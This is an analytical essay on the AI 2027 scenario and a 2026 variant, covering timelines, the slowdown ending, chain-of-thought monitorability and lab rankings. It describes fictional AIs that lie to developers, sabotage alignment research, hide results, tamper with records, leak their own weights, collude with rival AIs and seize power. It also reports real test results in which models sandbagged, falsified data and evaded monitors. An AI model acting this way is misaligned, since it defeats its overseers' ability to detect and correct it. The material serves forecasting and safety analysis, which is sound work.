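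Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, added in the same discussion that the AIs plotting together would also be the ones building the defensive technology, so they could leave out whatever would stop them or build it badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that defences would appear in time even without sabotage. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before such cases appeared.

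Tom Davidson, who studies rapid AI progress, thought OpenBrain's staff might be able to detect sabotage by asking human experts for their fifty best ideas for defence and comparing them with the AI's list. An obvious omission would give them reason to suspect the AI. Kokotajlo answered that outsiders rarely agree on whether an organisation is neglecting a good idea or acting in bad faith. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, thought the check could have a substantial effect if the whole company demanded it. Kokotajlo agreed but said that in his story the leaders trust Agent-5 and only a few employees are suspicious. The vote to continue therefore weakens defence, because people who trust an AI are less likely to check whether it is protecting them.

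They also disagreed about how far behind a defender could be. Davidson thought a loyal AI six months behind might still be in time, since a takeover and the spread of new physical infrastructure would take years. Kokotajlo expected an AI that far behind to lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but he expected that aligning an AI would delay a company by more than three months. Having several companies would not help if all their AIs were misaligned. Finnveden expected such AIs to work together against humans and share the gains, as Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI do.

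Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably look more like a messy war than the sudden attack in the story. But he expects humanity to be in a very bad position once a deceptive superintelligence has the government's trust, so the form of the attack would then matter little. Buterin's criticism weakens the scenario's account of extinction in 2030 more than its account of how people lose control in 2027. To keep control, people would need working defences, and AI advisers independent of OpenBrain, within weeks of the vote.

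His argument also gives the committee a reason to slow down. If good defences can hold off a stronger AI, DeepCent could not simply take over the world by pulling a few months ahead, so losing the lead would be less dangerous. Buterin concludes that racing to beat China adds to the risk, because nobody could resist a single dominant AI if it turned out to be misaligned. Kokotajlo agrees that there are alternatives to building one dominant AI. He would prefer international control of AI development, which he thinks could work even if attack generally beats defence, as he believes it does.

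### Disputes over speed

Buterin left aside the most common criticism, that AI will not advance as fast as the story requires. In *AI 2027*, AI progresses from the first superhuman programmer in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. At publication, the authors thought this could plausibly take up to five times as long, or happen five times as fast. A slower pace would leave more time to test Agent-4 and build defences, and a two-month pause would then give up less progress.

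When the story came out, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median was somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman programmer was 2030. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, he said that the story's dates had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing. He also described a trade-off between detail and likelihood, because each added claim could be wrong.

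Real progress was at first slower than in the story. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was happening at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also judged that China had not merged its AI companies or made the large push for compute that the story describes for mid-2026. China was about seven months behind, close to the predicted six, but it lacked the central project that helps DeepCent catch up in the story.

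The authors then moved their dates much earlier. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the story. Three months before the update, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by then.

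They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human team without AI. In the story it arrives in August 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down much. They published the forecasts quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

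Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought that they had moved in the right direction but perhaps too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He concluded that a good plan must work if the decisive events come in 2027 and include a fallback in case they come later.

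## AI 2027: the ending in which the company slows down

The other ending of *AI 2027* starts from the same evidence, but six of the ten committee members vote to slow down and reassess. Public pressure and their own fear of misalignment persuade them. The members who want to race still have a lot of influence, so OpenBrain first makes it harder for the copies of Agent-4 to communicate with one another, rather than turning Agent-4 off at once.

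### How OpenBrain catches Agent-4

Agent-4 now runs as half a million copies, which have been communicating almost telepathically through a shared memory bank. OpenBrain locks the memory bank, so the copies have to message each other in English on Slack, where weaker AIs are fast enough to read everything.

Agent-4 has already told many lies, and its copies must now keep them up without privately agreeing on what to say. Many copies invent new lies to protect the old ones. The alignment team looks for these lies and uses them to train a lie detector. OpenBrain had lie detectors before, but they flagged so many honest answers that everyone ignored them.

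The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who increase its expertise about fivefold and don't share the staff's assumptions. Together they retrace Agent-4's work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour.

The researchers take saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about this work. All the versions claim that the techniques are too complicated for humans to understand, an excuse simple enough for each to think of independently. But the researchers are experts, and when they ask detailed follow-up questions, the versions start to contradict one another.

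Suppose, using invented numbers, that two isolated versions have a 90% chance of giving compatible lies when answering each question. The chance that their stories still agree after twenty questions is about 12%. Honest versions could keep their answers consistent much more easily, because they would be describing the same experiments.

Exact copies of an AI might well invent the same lie when asked the same question, so the method works better if the versions differ. This is a good reason to use versions from several weeks. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that the team might also make partly random changes to the weights.

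The team uses the new lie detector to work out that Agent-4 has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability and hidden its results. Agent-4 wanted to use them to make the next AI loyal to itself. OpenBrain's leaders shut Agent-4 down and restart older models such as Agent-3.

Before the vote, the committee had only warning signs that an honest AI might also have produced. The questioning gave the committee much better evidence and seems to have taken only weeks. A member who thought the earlier evidence was too weak to justify a long pause could still have voted for a short one to allow the questioning.

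### Safer-1 and Safer-2

The enlarged team pursues dozens of lines of research and puts the most resources into making AIs think in English again. In training, the team rewards the new model for its work but never for thoughts that look good, because that might teach it to hide the bad ones, as an OpenAI model did in 2025.

The result is Safer-1, which is based on Agent-2 but without "neuralese", the strings of numbers that later models use for memory and reasoning. Other AIs reword its thoughts as it works, so it cannot easily hide a code in its choice of words. On large tasks, separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

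These changes make Safer-1 much weaker than Agent-4. By October, Agent-4 could make AI research 70 times faster, while Safer-1 barely reaches 20 times. One reason is that written words carry less information between reasoning steps than neuralese does.

Safer-1 is still misaligned because OpenBrain trained it in largely the same environment as Agent-4, and that environment encourages deception and power-seeking. But people can contain it because it cannot plot anything substantial without writing the plot down where they will see it. OpenBrain can therefore use it for alignment research without trusting it.

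Reading the model's thoughts also shows the team exactly how it is misaligned. Hundreds more researchers join and try different training methods. After each attempt, they compare the model's thoughts with the goals they meant to give it and adjust the training. If they could see only its behaviour, they might choose the model that was best at pretending to have those goals.

The improved training might keep the model unaware of its situation part of the time, so it has fewer chances to fake good behaviour. It might also use debates between AIs, and devote perhaps 40% of the compute budget to alignment training instead of 1%. By January 2028 the team has Safer-2, which is aligned, readable and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

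According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gets Agent-4 to help train Safer-1 because people working without AI would be too slow, and OpenBrain believes it can keep Agent-4 under control. But Agent-4 has a strong reason to sabotage its replacement, and the story does not explain how OpenBrain rules this out.

### How OpenBrain regains its lead

OpenBrain spends October training a model that is less capable than the one it had in September. The slowdown uses up its two-month lead, and DeepCent catches up by December.

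In November, the President tries to regain the lead by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and has them sell most of their compute to it. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The United States has about 70% in total, but the part OpenBrain doesn't hold is scattered, in critical use or hard to secure.

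OpenBrain now has five times as much compute as DeepCent. This advantage matters more than it used to because AIs do all the research on both sides, so DeepCent can no longer count on brilliant human researchers to make up for a shortage of chips, as they sometimes could before. By February 2028, OpenBrain's newest model, Safer-3, speeds up research 200 times, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's AI. American cyberattacks, and the precautions China takes against them, also slow DeepCent by about 40%.

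This merger resembles the one Aschenbrenner predicted, except that it comes after the intelligence explosion has begun. It requires the rival companies to cooperate. Their leaders have less confidence in OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain does, but they accept token payments and file no lawsuits in return for a place in the merged project.

If OpenBrain had to pause again in 2028, the President could not give it a comparable supply of chips again, because the company already has nearly all the American compute it can easily use.

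### From failed talks to a deal between AIs

The merger frightens China, which now expects the United States to build a lead that China can never close. In December 2027, China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if that doesn't happen. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and an agency to monitor AI development.

Both countries have been working on ways to verify an agreement, but neither wants to appear to give in, and neither is convinced that the technology would catch the other cheating. The talks produce nothing. The United States tightens its export controls and requires location-tracking devices on all chips.

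DeepCent suspects that its own AI is as misaligned as Agent-4 was, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. It needs a quick fix that does not make the AI much weaker. Hundreds of experts claim to have one. DeepCent knows even less about alignment than OpenBrain did in August, and it chooses a fix that does not work.

In February Safer-3, also an excellent adviser, describes three strategies to the President. The United States could hold its AIs back and let China overtake it, race for a decisive advantage and risk war, or make a deal. The President decides to try to win outright. Both countries start building robot factories, many of them for their armed forces.

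Safer-4, a superintelligence, follows in April. At a summit in June, American diplomats warn China that its new model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer tests that China can run itself. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests, but the Chinese don't believe this.

In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it doesn't care about China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. Because Safer-4's side is stronger, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells China only about a decoy peace treaty.

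The two AIs do not trust each other, so they design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding goal is to enforce their agreement. Both countries gradually replace their chips with ones that can run only AIs that obey the agreement. If a country broke the agreement after replacing 30% of its chips, it would have to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as the other country.

In the race ending, an AI of the same name, created in much the same way, kills nearly everyone. That does not happen in this ending because one of the two AIs that designed it is working for people. By 2029 poverty is disappearing and medicine is advancing quickly. In 2030 China's AI helps protesters overthrow the Chinese government without bloodshed, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

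### One chance with Safer-4

Nobody can read Safer-4's thoughts as the team read those of Safer-1. Each new model depends on an older one to check it:

| Model | Ability | Who can follow its reasoning | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | Speeds up research 20 times | People | Misaligned |
| Safer-2 | Matches Agent-4 in October | People | Aligned |
| Safer-3 | Speeds up research 200 times | Safer-2, but not people | Strong enough evidence for researchers to let it design Safer-4 |
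| Safer-4 | Superintelligent | Older AIs, at best | Tests look good, but experts disagree |

AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe. If the team made a mistake earlier, it will not find out until too late. Its members know they have "just one shot to get this right". Some beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind, and OpenBrain continues.

OpenBrain's choice in April is much like the one the committee faced in October 2027. OpenBrain now has better evidence, but it gives the same reason for not waiting that the losing side gave in October. The whole slowdown has delayed superintelligence by about four months compared with the race ending.

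### What has to go right

| What the ending needs | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|
| Six committee members vote to slow down | The race ending |
| Isolated versions of Agent-4 tell different lies | The team has only its original warning signs, and the members who want to race may win a second vote |
| People can understand the research Agent-4 hid | They cannot tell whether it is lying or simply beyond them |
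| An AI that thinks in English can still speed up research about 20 times | DeepCent pulls far ahead before Safer-2 is ready |
| Safer-1 writes down what it is really planning | It can plot unseen, and Safer-2 may only look aligned |
| The team finds a way to align Safer-2 within about two months | OpenBrain must use a misaligned AI or let DeepCent overtake it |
| Rival companies accept the merger | Lawsuits delay it, and OpenBrain may not regain its lead |
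| China does not attack | War, perhaps beginning with an invasion of Taiwan |
| Each model passes good goals to the next, up to Safer-4 | An AI takeover, as in the race ending |
| DeepCent-2 is weaker than Safer-4 and willing to betray China | The arms race continues unless the two governments can agree |
| The committee does not use Safer-4 to seize power | A dictatorship that nobody can remove |

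If each of these eleven events independently had a 90% chance of happening, the chance of all eleven would be about 31%. At 80% each, it would be about 9%. These probabilities are invented, and the events are not independent, since a team that can read its AI's thoughts is more likely to align it. Some failures might also be fixable. For example, a President who lost a lawsuit over the merger could ask Congress for a new law.

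The ending relies on the Chinese AI's betrayal, which is odd because the Americans then benefit from China's failure to align its AI. If DeepCent had aligned its AI, the world might not have been worse off. Two governments with obedient superintelligences could still use something like Consensus-1 to enforce a treaty, and China would have had an honest negotiator.

### Whether AIs will keep thinking in readable words

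The most important technical assumption is that Safer-1 writes down its real plans in words that people understand. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) breaks this kind of assumption into five conditions. The model must need written reasoning for complex work, the text must be readable, and it must faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. A monitor must also be able to spot harmful behaviour from the text and learn more from it than from the model's actions.

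In 2025 there was a good case that these conditions could hold. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, called readable reasoning "a unique opportunity for AI safety", though an imperfect one. In a talk that November, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), Tomek Korbak of OpenAI gave two reasons for hope: the standard design of language models forced them to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and they struggled to leave things out even when told to. In December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers.

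But models often left out what had influenced them. In one test, researchers put hints in questions and checked whether models that used a hint admitted it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1 did so only 39% of the time. This is weaker evidence against Safer-1 than it looks, because a model can use a hint without much thought, while a plot to deceive hundreds of researchers for months would take far more planning.

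OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. Astra often wrote little or no reasoning. When it wrote more, most of the difference from the previous model disappeared, but in a few tests it still gave convincing reasons that left out what had actually changed its answer.

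Astra could also do much more without writing anything down. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of tasks it could do this way might have grown about tenfold. If Safer-1 had the same ability, it could do more of its plotting without leaving a written record.

OpenAI also told Astra to underperform on purpose, and monitors built to detect this did not catch it. Agent-4 sabotages alignment research in the same way. A monitor that sees only an AI's actions can catch it deleting a database, but cannot easily tell whether it did poor safety research deliberately. Reading the AI's reasoning is therefore most valuable for detecting this kind of sabotage, which is the misbehaviour that threatens OpenBrain most.

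There is still some hope. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so its writing might still reveal a plan that needed a lot of written reasoning. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. Without such instructions, Astra behaved better than its predecessor. In a simulated research task by Apollo Research, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the previous model. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it was being tested in about half of Apollo's samples, so its good behaviour may not carry over to real work.

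Astra's design also caused alarm. The technology site The Information reported that Astra is a "looped" model, which can repeat the same internal calculation several times before it writes the next piece of text. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that the loop runs within each step and does not pass hidden reasoning from one step to the next. Astra's reported design is therefore still some way from neuralese. But experts told Fortune, in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), that other companies might copy it and go further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

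OpenAI's explanation of the change is more worrying for OpenBrain's plan. OpenAI says Astra became better during training at controlling what it wrote. The company is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the reasoning to any significant extent, and quite confident that the new design was not the cause. OpenBrain's basic method is to remove neuralese and stop grading the thoughts, and Astra's case suggests this may not be enough. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected that OpenBrain would also need stronger techniques, and assumed researchers would have developed them by 2027.

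Other developers have seen smaller changes. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its written reasoning than an earlier version. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's past models, but that its reasoning was still legible and it did not hide its thoughts unprompted. Developers may be reluctant to accept the drawbacks of readable reasoning unless they know their competitors will too, and the same problem makes it hard for them to slow down.

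The trend could reverse. OpenAI is trying to undo the change in future models and is developing monitors that read internal activity instead of text. It has promised not to let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* is more pessimistic, giving a very high chance that within a year companies will no longer be able to rely on written reasoning as they do now. That year would end around autumn 2027, when OpenBrain's committee votes in the scenario.

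The assumption was reasonable when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, but by late 2026 it had become much more doubtful. A company that wanted to follow OpenBrain's example should build its Safer-1 before a crisis. It could keep a readable model up to date alongside its best one and measure how much weaker the readable one was. If the stronger model then looked dangerous, the company could fall back on the readable one.

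### Who controls Safer-4

Even if Safer-4 is perfectly aligned, it takes orders from the Oversight Committee. After the merger, the committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, and some of its members fantasise about taking over the world.

They could do it by secretly training the AIs to be loyal to them, and then having those AIs make their successors loyal too. They could also use their official positions. A President might claim command of all military AIs, or an executive might order the AIs to obey only the executive.

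The committee requires all its members to approve any change to the AIs' goals. Each member can also see what the others ask the AIs to do, so none of them can secretly get a superintelligence's help against the rest. Being able to read the AIs' reasoning also makes it easier to detect a hidden loyalty, but people lose that protection with Safer-3, whose thoughts they can no longer follow.

These safeguards protect the members from one another more than they protect the public. The committee releases a smaller version of Safer-4 that is secretly instructed to make people feel better about AI. When voters ask the Vice President who controls the AIs, he gives no details. The committee does give both parties equal access to AI advice in the 2028 election, partly from idealism and partly because members fear that someone would otherwise tell the press.

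*AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power. If its members disagree, some might appeal to Congress, which could then demand control of the AIs and perhaps return that control to the public. But other members may be ambitious, or afraid that a more open government would uncover their past crimes. Safer-4's successors could give them a way to take over with very little risk. *AI 2027*'s summary calls this part "OpenBrain Committee takeover", even though the committee mostly uses its power well.

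### Why the authors do not recommend it

Kokotajlo and colleagues reject many of the choices in this ending and say that it relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment. They describe it as their best guess at how people could muddle through with hard work, luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They wrote it partly to get people more optimistic than themselves to explain what success would look like. They thought Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be aiming for something like this ending, and invited both companies to describe their own plans in similar detail.

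Plan A, which they do recommend, depends on the kind of agreement that the diplomats in this ending fail to reach in December 2027. With such an agreement, companies in several countries would develop superintelligence over many years instead of one year, according to Axios's *First look* (2026).

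## Three companies a month apart: a 2026 variant of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, the argument against pausing is mostly about China, because OpenBrain's American rivals are well behind. By early 2026, several American companies were close to the lead, and Steven Veld, a fellow at the AI safety research programme MATS, wrote a version of the scenario to reflect this. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published by the AI Futures Project, makes two main changes. Two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4, which OpenBrain simply shuts down in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, fights back.

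Veld also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent, and the AIs better at persuasion. He keeps the dates the same to avoid changing too much at once. Veld expects that much the same story could happen in 2030 or 2035, because the story depends less on when AI takes over AI research than on how fast AI improves afterwards.

### Early 2027: speed and sales

OpenBrain must first decide whether to switch its models from readable reasoning to neuralese. If it doesn't, a rival that does might pass it within weeks, so OpenBrain switches and NeuroMorph follows. Elaris tries neuralese, finds that it makes cheating harder to catch, and goes back to readable text. By summer Elaris is so far behind that it switches too, though it first uses NeuroMorph's research to avoid the earlier misbehaviour.

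In May the companies must decide whether to sell their best models. Waiting would give engineers time to fix faults and leave more chips for research. But the first company to sell gets the customers and investors it needs to fund more data centres, so a new wave of AI agents goes on the market and unemployment jumps.

A hospital network then asks NeuroMorph's AI to update its medication software. The AI removes a safety check to make the program faster, and four intensive-care patients die. The AI's records show that it knew about the overdose risk and told nobody. After protests, Congress requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy their leading models for testing, and provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. Competition contributes to the accident, but the accident also alerts the public and the government months before Agent-4 exists.

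In the summer, there are rumours that OpenBrain's current model, Agent-3, is only pretending to be aligned. OpenBrain could still slow down, but it carries on. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute used for safety from 4% to 9%, and Elaris uses 7%, while OpenBrain uses 3% and pulls further ahead. The heads of NeuroMorph and Elaris start to discuss a merger.

### October: a rival's AI tests Agent-4

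OpenBrain finishes Agent-4 in September. Agent-4 expects its developers to discover its real goals, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. At DeepCent, the copy secretly allies with the company's own misaligned AI, Deep-1. The United States has far more compute, so Deep-1 expects to lose to an American AI without help.

As in *AI 2027*, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's warning in October. OpenBrain's only choices in *AI 2027* were to keep using Agent-4 or return to an older, much weaker model. In this variant the country has another option, because a different company also has a strong AI. Elaris and NeuroMorph merge and make Elara-3 their main model, and the President orders that Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other.

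In a week, the two AIs run hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to devise. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, and it draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour. The human experts find the results ambiguous. They conclude that if either AI is adversarially misaligned, more training probably won't fix it, and its developer would have to start again with a different method.

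The President decides that the country cannot run an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" and orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. This is a fairly low standard of proof, but it is easier to accept when the country can keep using Elara-3, under strict controls, while the tests continue.

### November and December: Agent-4 fights back

DeepCent also stops using Agent-4, but its own AI has learned enough to be nearly as capable. DeepCent renames it Deep-2, and the United States falls behind China for the first time. The President uses the Defense Production Act to combine American compute, as in *AI 2027*, but can now choose which company receives it. Elara-3 looks increasingly trustworthy, unlike OpenBrain's older Agent-3, so the President gives Elaris most of OpenBrain's compute. Elaris devotes 20% of its total compute to alignment and control.

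Agent-4 had sent copies of itself elsewhere before DeepCent turned it off. It now publishes its weights and offers to help governments that fear American domination. The United States threatens to punish any country that uses Agent-4. It also offers 15% of its AI compute, with access to Elara-3, to countries that let American inspectors check their data centres. Its closest allies get limited votes on the committee that oversees American AI. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, still refuse and begin using Agent-4. Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain influence over several armed forces but estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world.

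On December 4, Iran attacks an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States has just regained a narrow lead, and its leaders are tempted to ignore the threats. Elara-3 advises a deal, because misaligned AIs are influencing the other side and do not fear retaliation as people do. The United States strikes back at Iran but goes no further.

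Agent-4 and Deep-2 then offer Elara-3 a bargain in which they leave Earth alone and take most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 is on the stronger side but accepts the smaller share because it would rather take less than risk everything in a war. The White House agrees. Other countries see only an arms-control treaty, which shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute for the first months of 2028. As in *AI 2027*, the AIs design Consensus-1, this time to enforce both the treaty and the secret bargain.

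Elara-3 helps to overthrow China's leaders and other authoritarian governments, and a world government led by the United States ends up running human affairs. But that government has no claim to three quarters of space, and it is bound by a treaty enforced by an AI that people did not design. Veld could equally imagine the treaty collapsing into a world war, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to work out. So the ending is weak evidence that such a treaty would last.

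### What each change does

| Change from *AI 2027* | Main effects in the story |
|---|---|
| Two American rivals one month behind | Companies sell powerful models early, and Elara-3 is available to test and replace Agent-4 |
| Agent-4 fights back | China takes the lead, several countries come to depend on Agent-4, and people give up most of space |
| Alignment is slightly easier | Elara-3 is trustworthy |
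| The government is more competent | The President acts on uncertain evidence and later accepts a deal |

The story contains little about whether close competition makes companies neglect safety. Veld gave this effect little weight because in *AI 2027* OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its compute on alignment, which leaves little to cut.

With only a one-month lead, OpenBrain probably would not pause by choice, but the government could still order it to. At the start of 2027, China is about six months behind OpenBrain. If OpenBrain stopped for three months, it would end up two months behind the new American leader, but the United States would still be about five months ahead of China. OpenBrain's executives would lose the race, while the President would lose only one month of the lead over China. Close rivals would therefore have given the executives and officials on *AI 2027*'s committee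 opposing incentives. This difference depends on the government stopping only one company. If all three had dangerous systems, stopping them would use up the lead over China as quickly as stopping OpenBrain would in the original scenario.

The story would probably have ended better with close rivals but no resistance from Agent-4. The United States would have had Elara-3 and a large advantage in compute, and DeepCent would not have had Agent-4's help. The worst combination would probably have been resistance without close rivals, because OpenBrain would have had to build a safer model from an older one while Agent-4 was helping China.

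All of this depends on Elara-3 being aligned. Veld points out that having more companies makes it more likely that at least one builds an aligned AI, and also that at least one builds a misaligned one. If each of three companies had an independent 30% chance of success, there would be about a 66% chance that at least one succeeded and a 97% chance that at least one failed. The 30% figure is invented, and real companies are more likely to succeed or fail together because they use similar methods.

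The government's competence matters a great deal but comes too late to prevent the worst losses. If the President had let Agent-4 continue, the story might have looked like the race ending. But China already had a copy of Agent-4 several weeks before the shutdown order. To prevent that, OpenBrain or the federal security staff posted there would have had to stop relying on Agent-4 to protect the company's computers. The treaty also needed early preparation; Veld notes that the methods for checking compliance work only because people had invested in them beforehand.

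### Objections and the author's answers

Kokotajlo found the sequence of upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have followed. But he took the story seriously because similar things often happen when his group acts out such crises. He also admitted that his own slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

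One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project blog thought that the public would forget four hospital deaths within days, and that it might take about 10,000 deaths to change policy. People who did care might demand a ban on AI rather than better alignment. Veld replied that the strongest measures in the story come from the President, whose defence and intelligence advisers tend to notice such dangers before Congress or the public does. Veld also thought it quite likely that the real response would be inadequate. The voluntary accord that followed the attack on Hugging Face in 2026 looks more like the reader's forecast than the government's response in the story.

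Another reader asked why Agent-4 and Deep-2 would reveal their weapons in order to bargain, when they had worked so hard to hide them. Veld answered that they planned to attack at once if there was no deal, so they would lose little by giving a warning. The reader also thought other countries would be suspicious when the United States gave up its advantage. Veld agreed but expected them to sign anyway, because their alternatives are war or an American superintelligence, and every advanced AI is urging them to accept. This answer relies heavily on the assumption that AIs are extremely persuasive.

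Veld and a reader also disagreed about sabotage. The reader expected countries to attack chip factories, power supplies and staff, which could slow AI development considerably. Veld had estimated in a longer draft that cyberattacks would slow it by only about 10%, and thought that bombing factories would provoke a much stronger reaction. Veld considered an attack on Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, plausible enough to deserve its own scenario. If the reader is right, a country that is behind has an easier way to force a slowdown than the one in the story.

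One commenter on the AI Futures Project blog doubted that Elara-3 would be so well aligned. Veld replied that this part reflected a personal view and that most of the Project was less optimistic. This is probably Veld's most important concession, since without Elara-3 the President has no safe AI to fall back on. Another commenter asked whether a merger of two top companies would break antitrust law. The story does not address this, and a court challenge in October would have delayed the merger at a critical time.

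### How close the real companies are

One reader wanted the story to name real companies, since Google might behave differently from Anthropic in the same position. Late-2026 rankings support the assumption of a close race, but no company is consistently ahead in them.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for about a year from March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. After Anthropic took the lead in February 2024, first place changed hands 17 times, and The Decoder reported that a model typically held it for about seven weeks.

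In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the following scores:

| Company | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 166 |

Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Google's three-point gap equaled about two and a half months of progress. If progress had doubled in speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the gap was a little over one month. The scores are too uncertain to distinguish between these figures. Epoch's mid-2026 table put one leading model at 161, with a range from 158 to 169.

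A month later, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied again at about 174, with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) tested both models on tasks from Epoch's own work and also listed them as the top two on the index.

Other rankings order the companies differently. *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests* (Linford, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first on the Artificial Analysis index in late October. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on tests of commercially valuable work but found it weak at software engineering. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) had found a similar pattern in the earlier model, which led in mathematics but was three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software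 engineering. A company can therefore lead overall and still be behind in software engineering, which matters for automating AI research.

China may be less far behind than the six months in the story. On December 3, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, was 93 days behind the best closed models. However, Mantell and Stewart found that the best downloadable model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

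These rankings mostly compare models that companies have released, whereas OpenBrain's one-month lead is in the AI it uses for its own research. Parekh notes that OpenAI has an unreleased model that predicts text better than any model it sells. Anthropic and Google may also have stronger private models, so companies with equally capable public models could have private ones that are months apart. A company deciding whether to pause would have to guess how capable its rivals' private models were.

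## Slowing down alone: AI 2040's Plan C and Anthropic's 2026 delay

A leader that doesn't know exactly how far ahead it is can still stop and use whatever lead it has to work on safety. *AI 2040* calls this Plan C and compares it with four other ways the United States could respond to superintelligence. In the story, the 2028 presidential election is mostly about AI. The AI education company SmarterX describes the plans as the candidates' competing platforms. One of the plans takes effect in 2029.

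| Plan | What the United States does | The authors' view |
|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a deal with China to slow down together | Recommended |
| B | Leads a coalition against China and sabotages Chinese AI projects to gain time | Fragile, and worse than A or S even if it goes well |
| C | Burns its lead by pausing alone for a few months | Bad, but better than D |
| D | Races to superintelligence | Atrocious |
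| S | Seeks to shut down the development of superintelligence | Appealing, but unstable and hard to get support for |

A pause without a deal is the whole of Plan C, but it can also be the first step of Plan A. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, would begin with a pause, negotiate for Plan A or Plan S, and turn to Plan B only if the talks failed. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks the country is still mostly following Plan D.

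### What happens in Plan C

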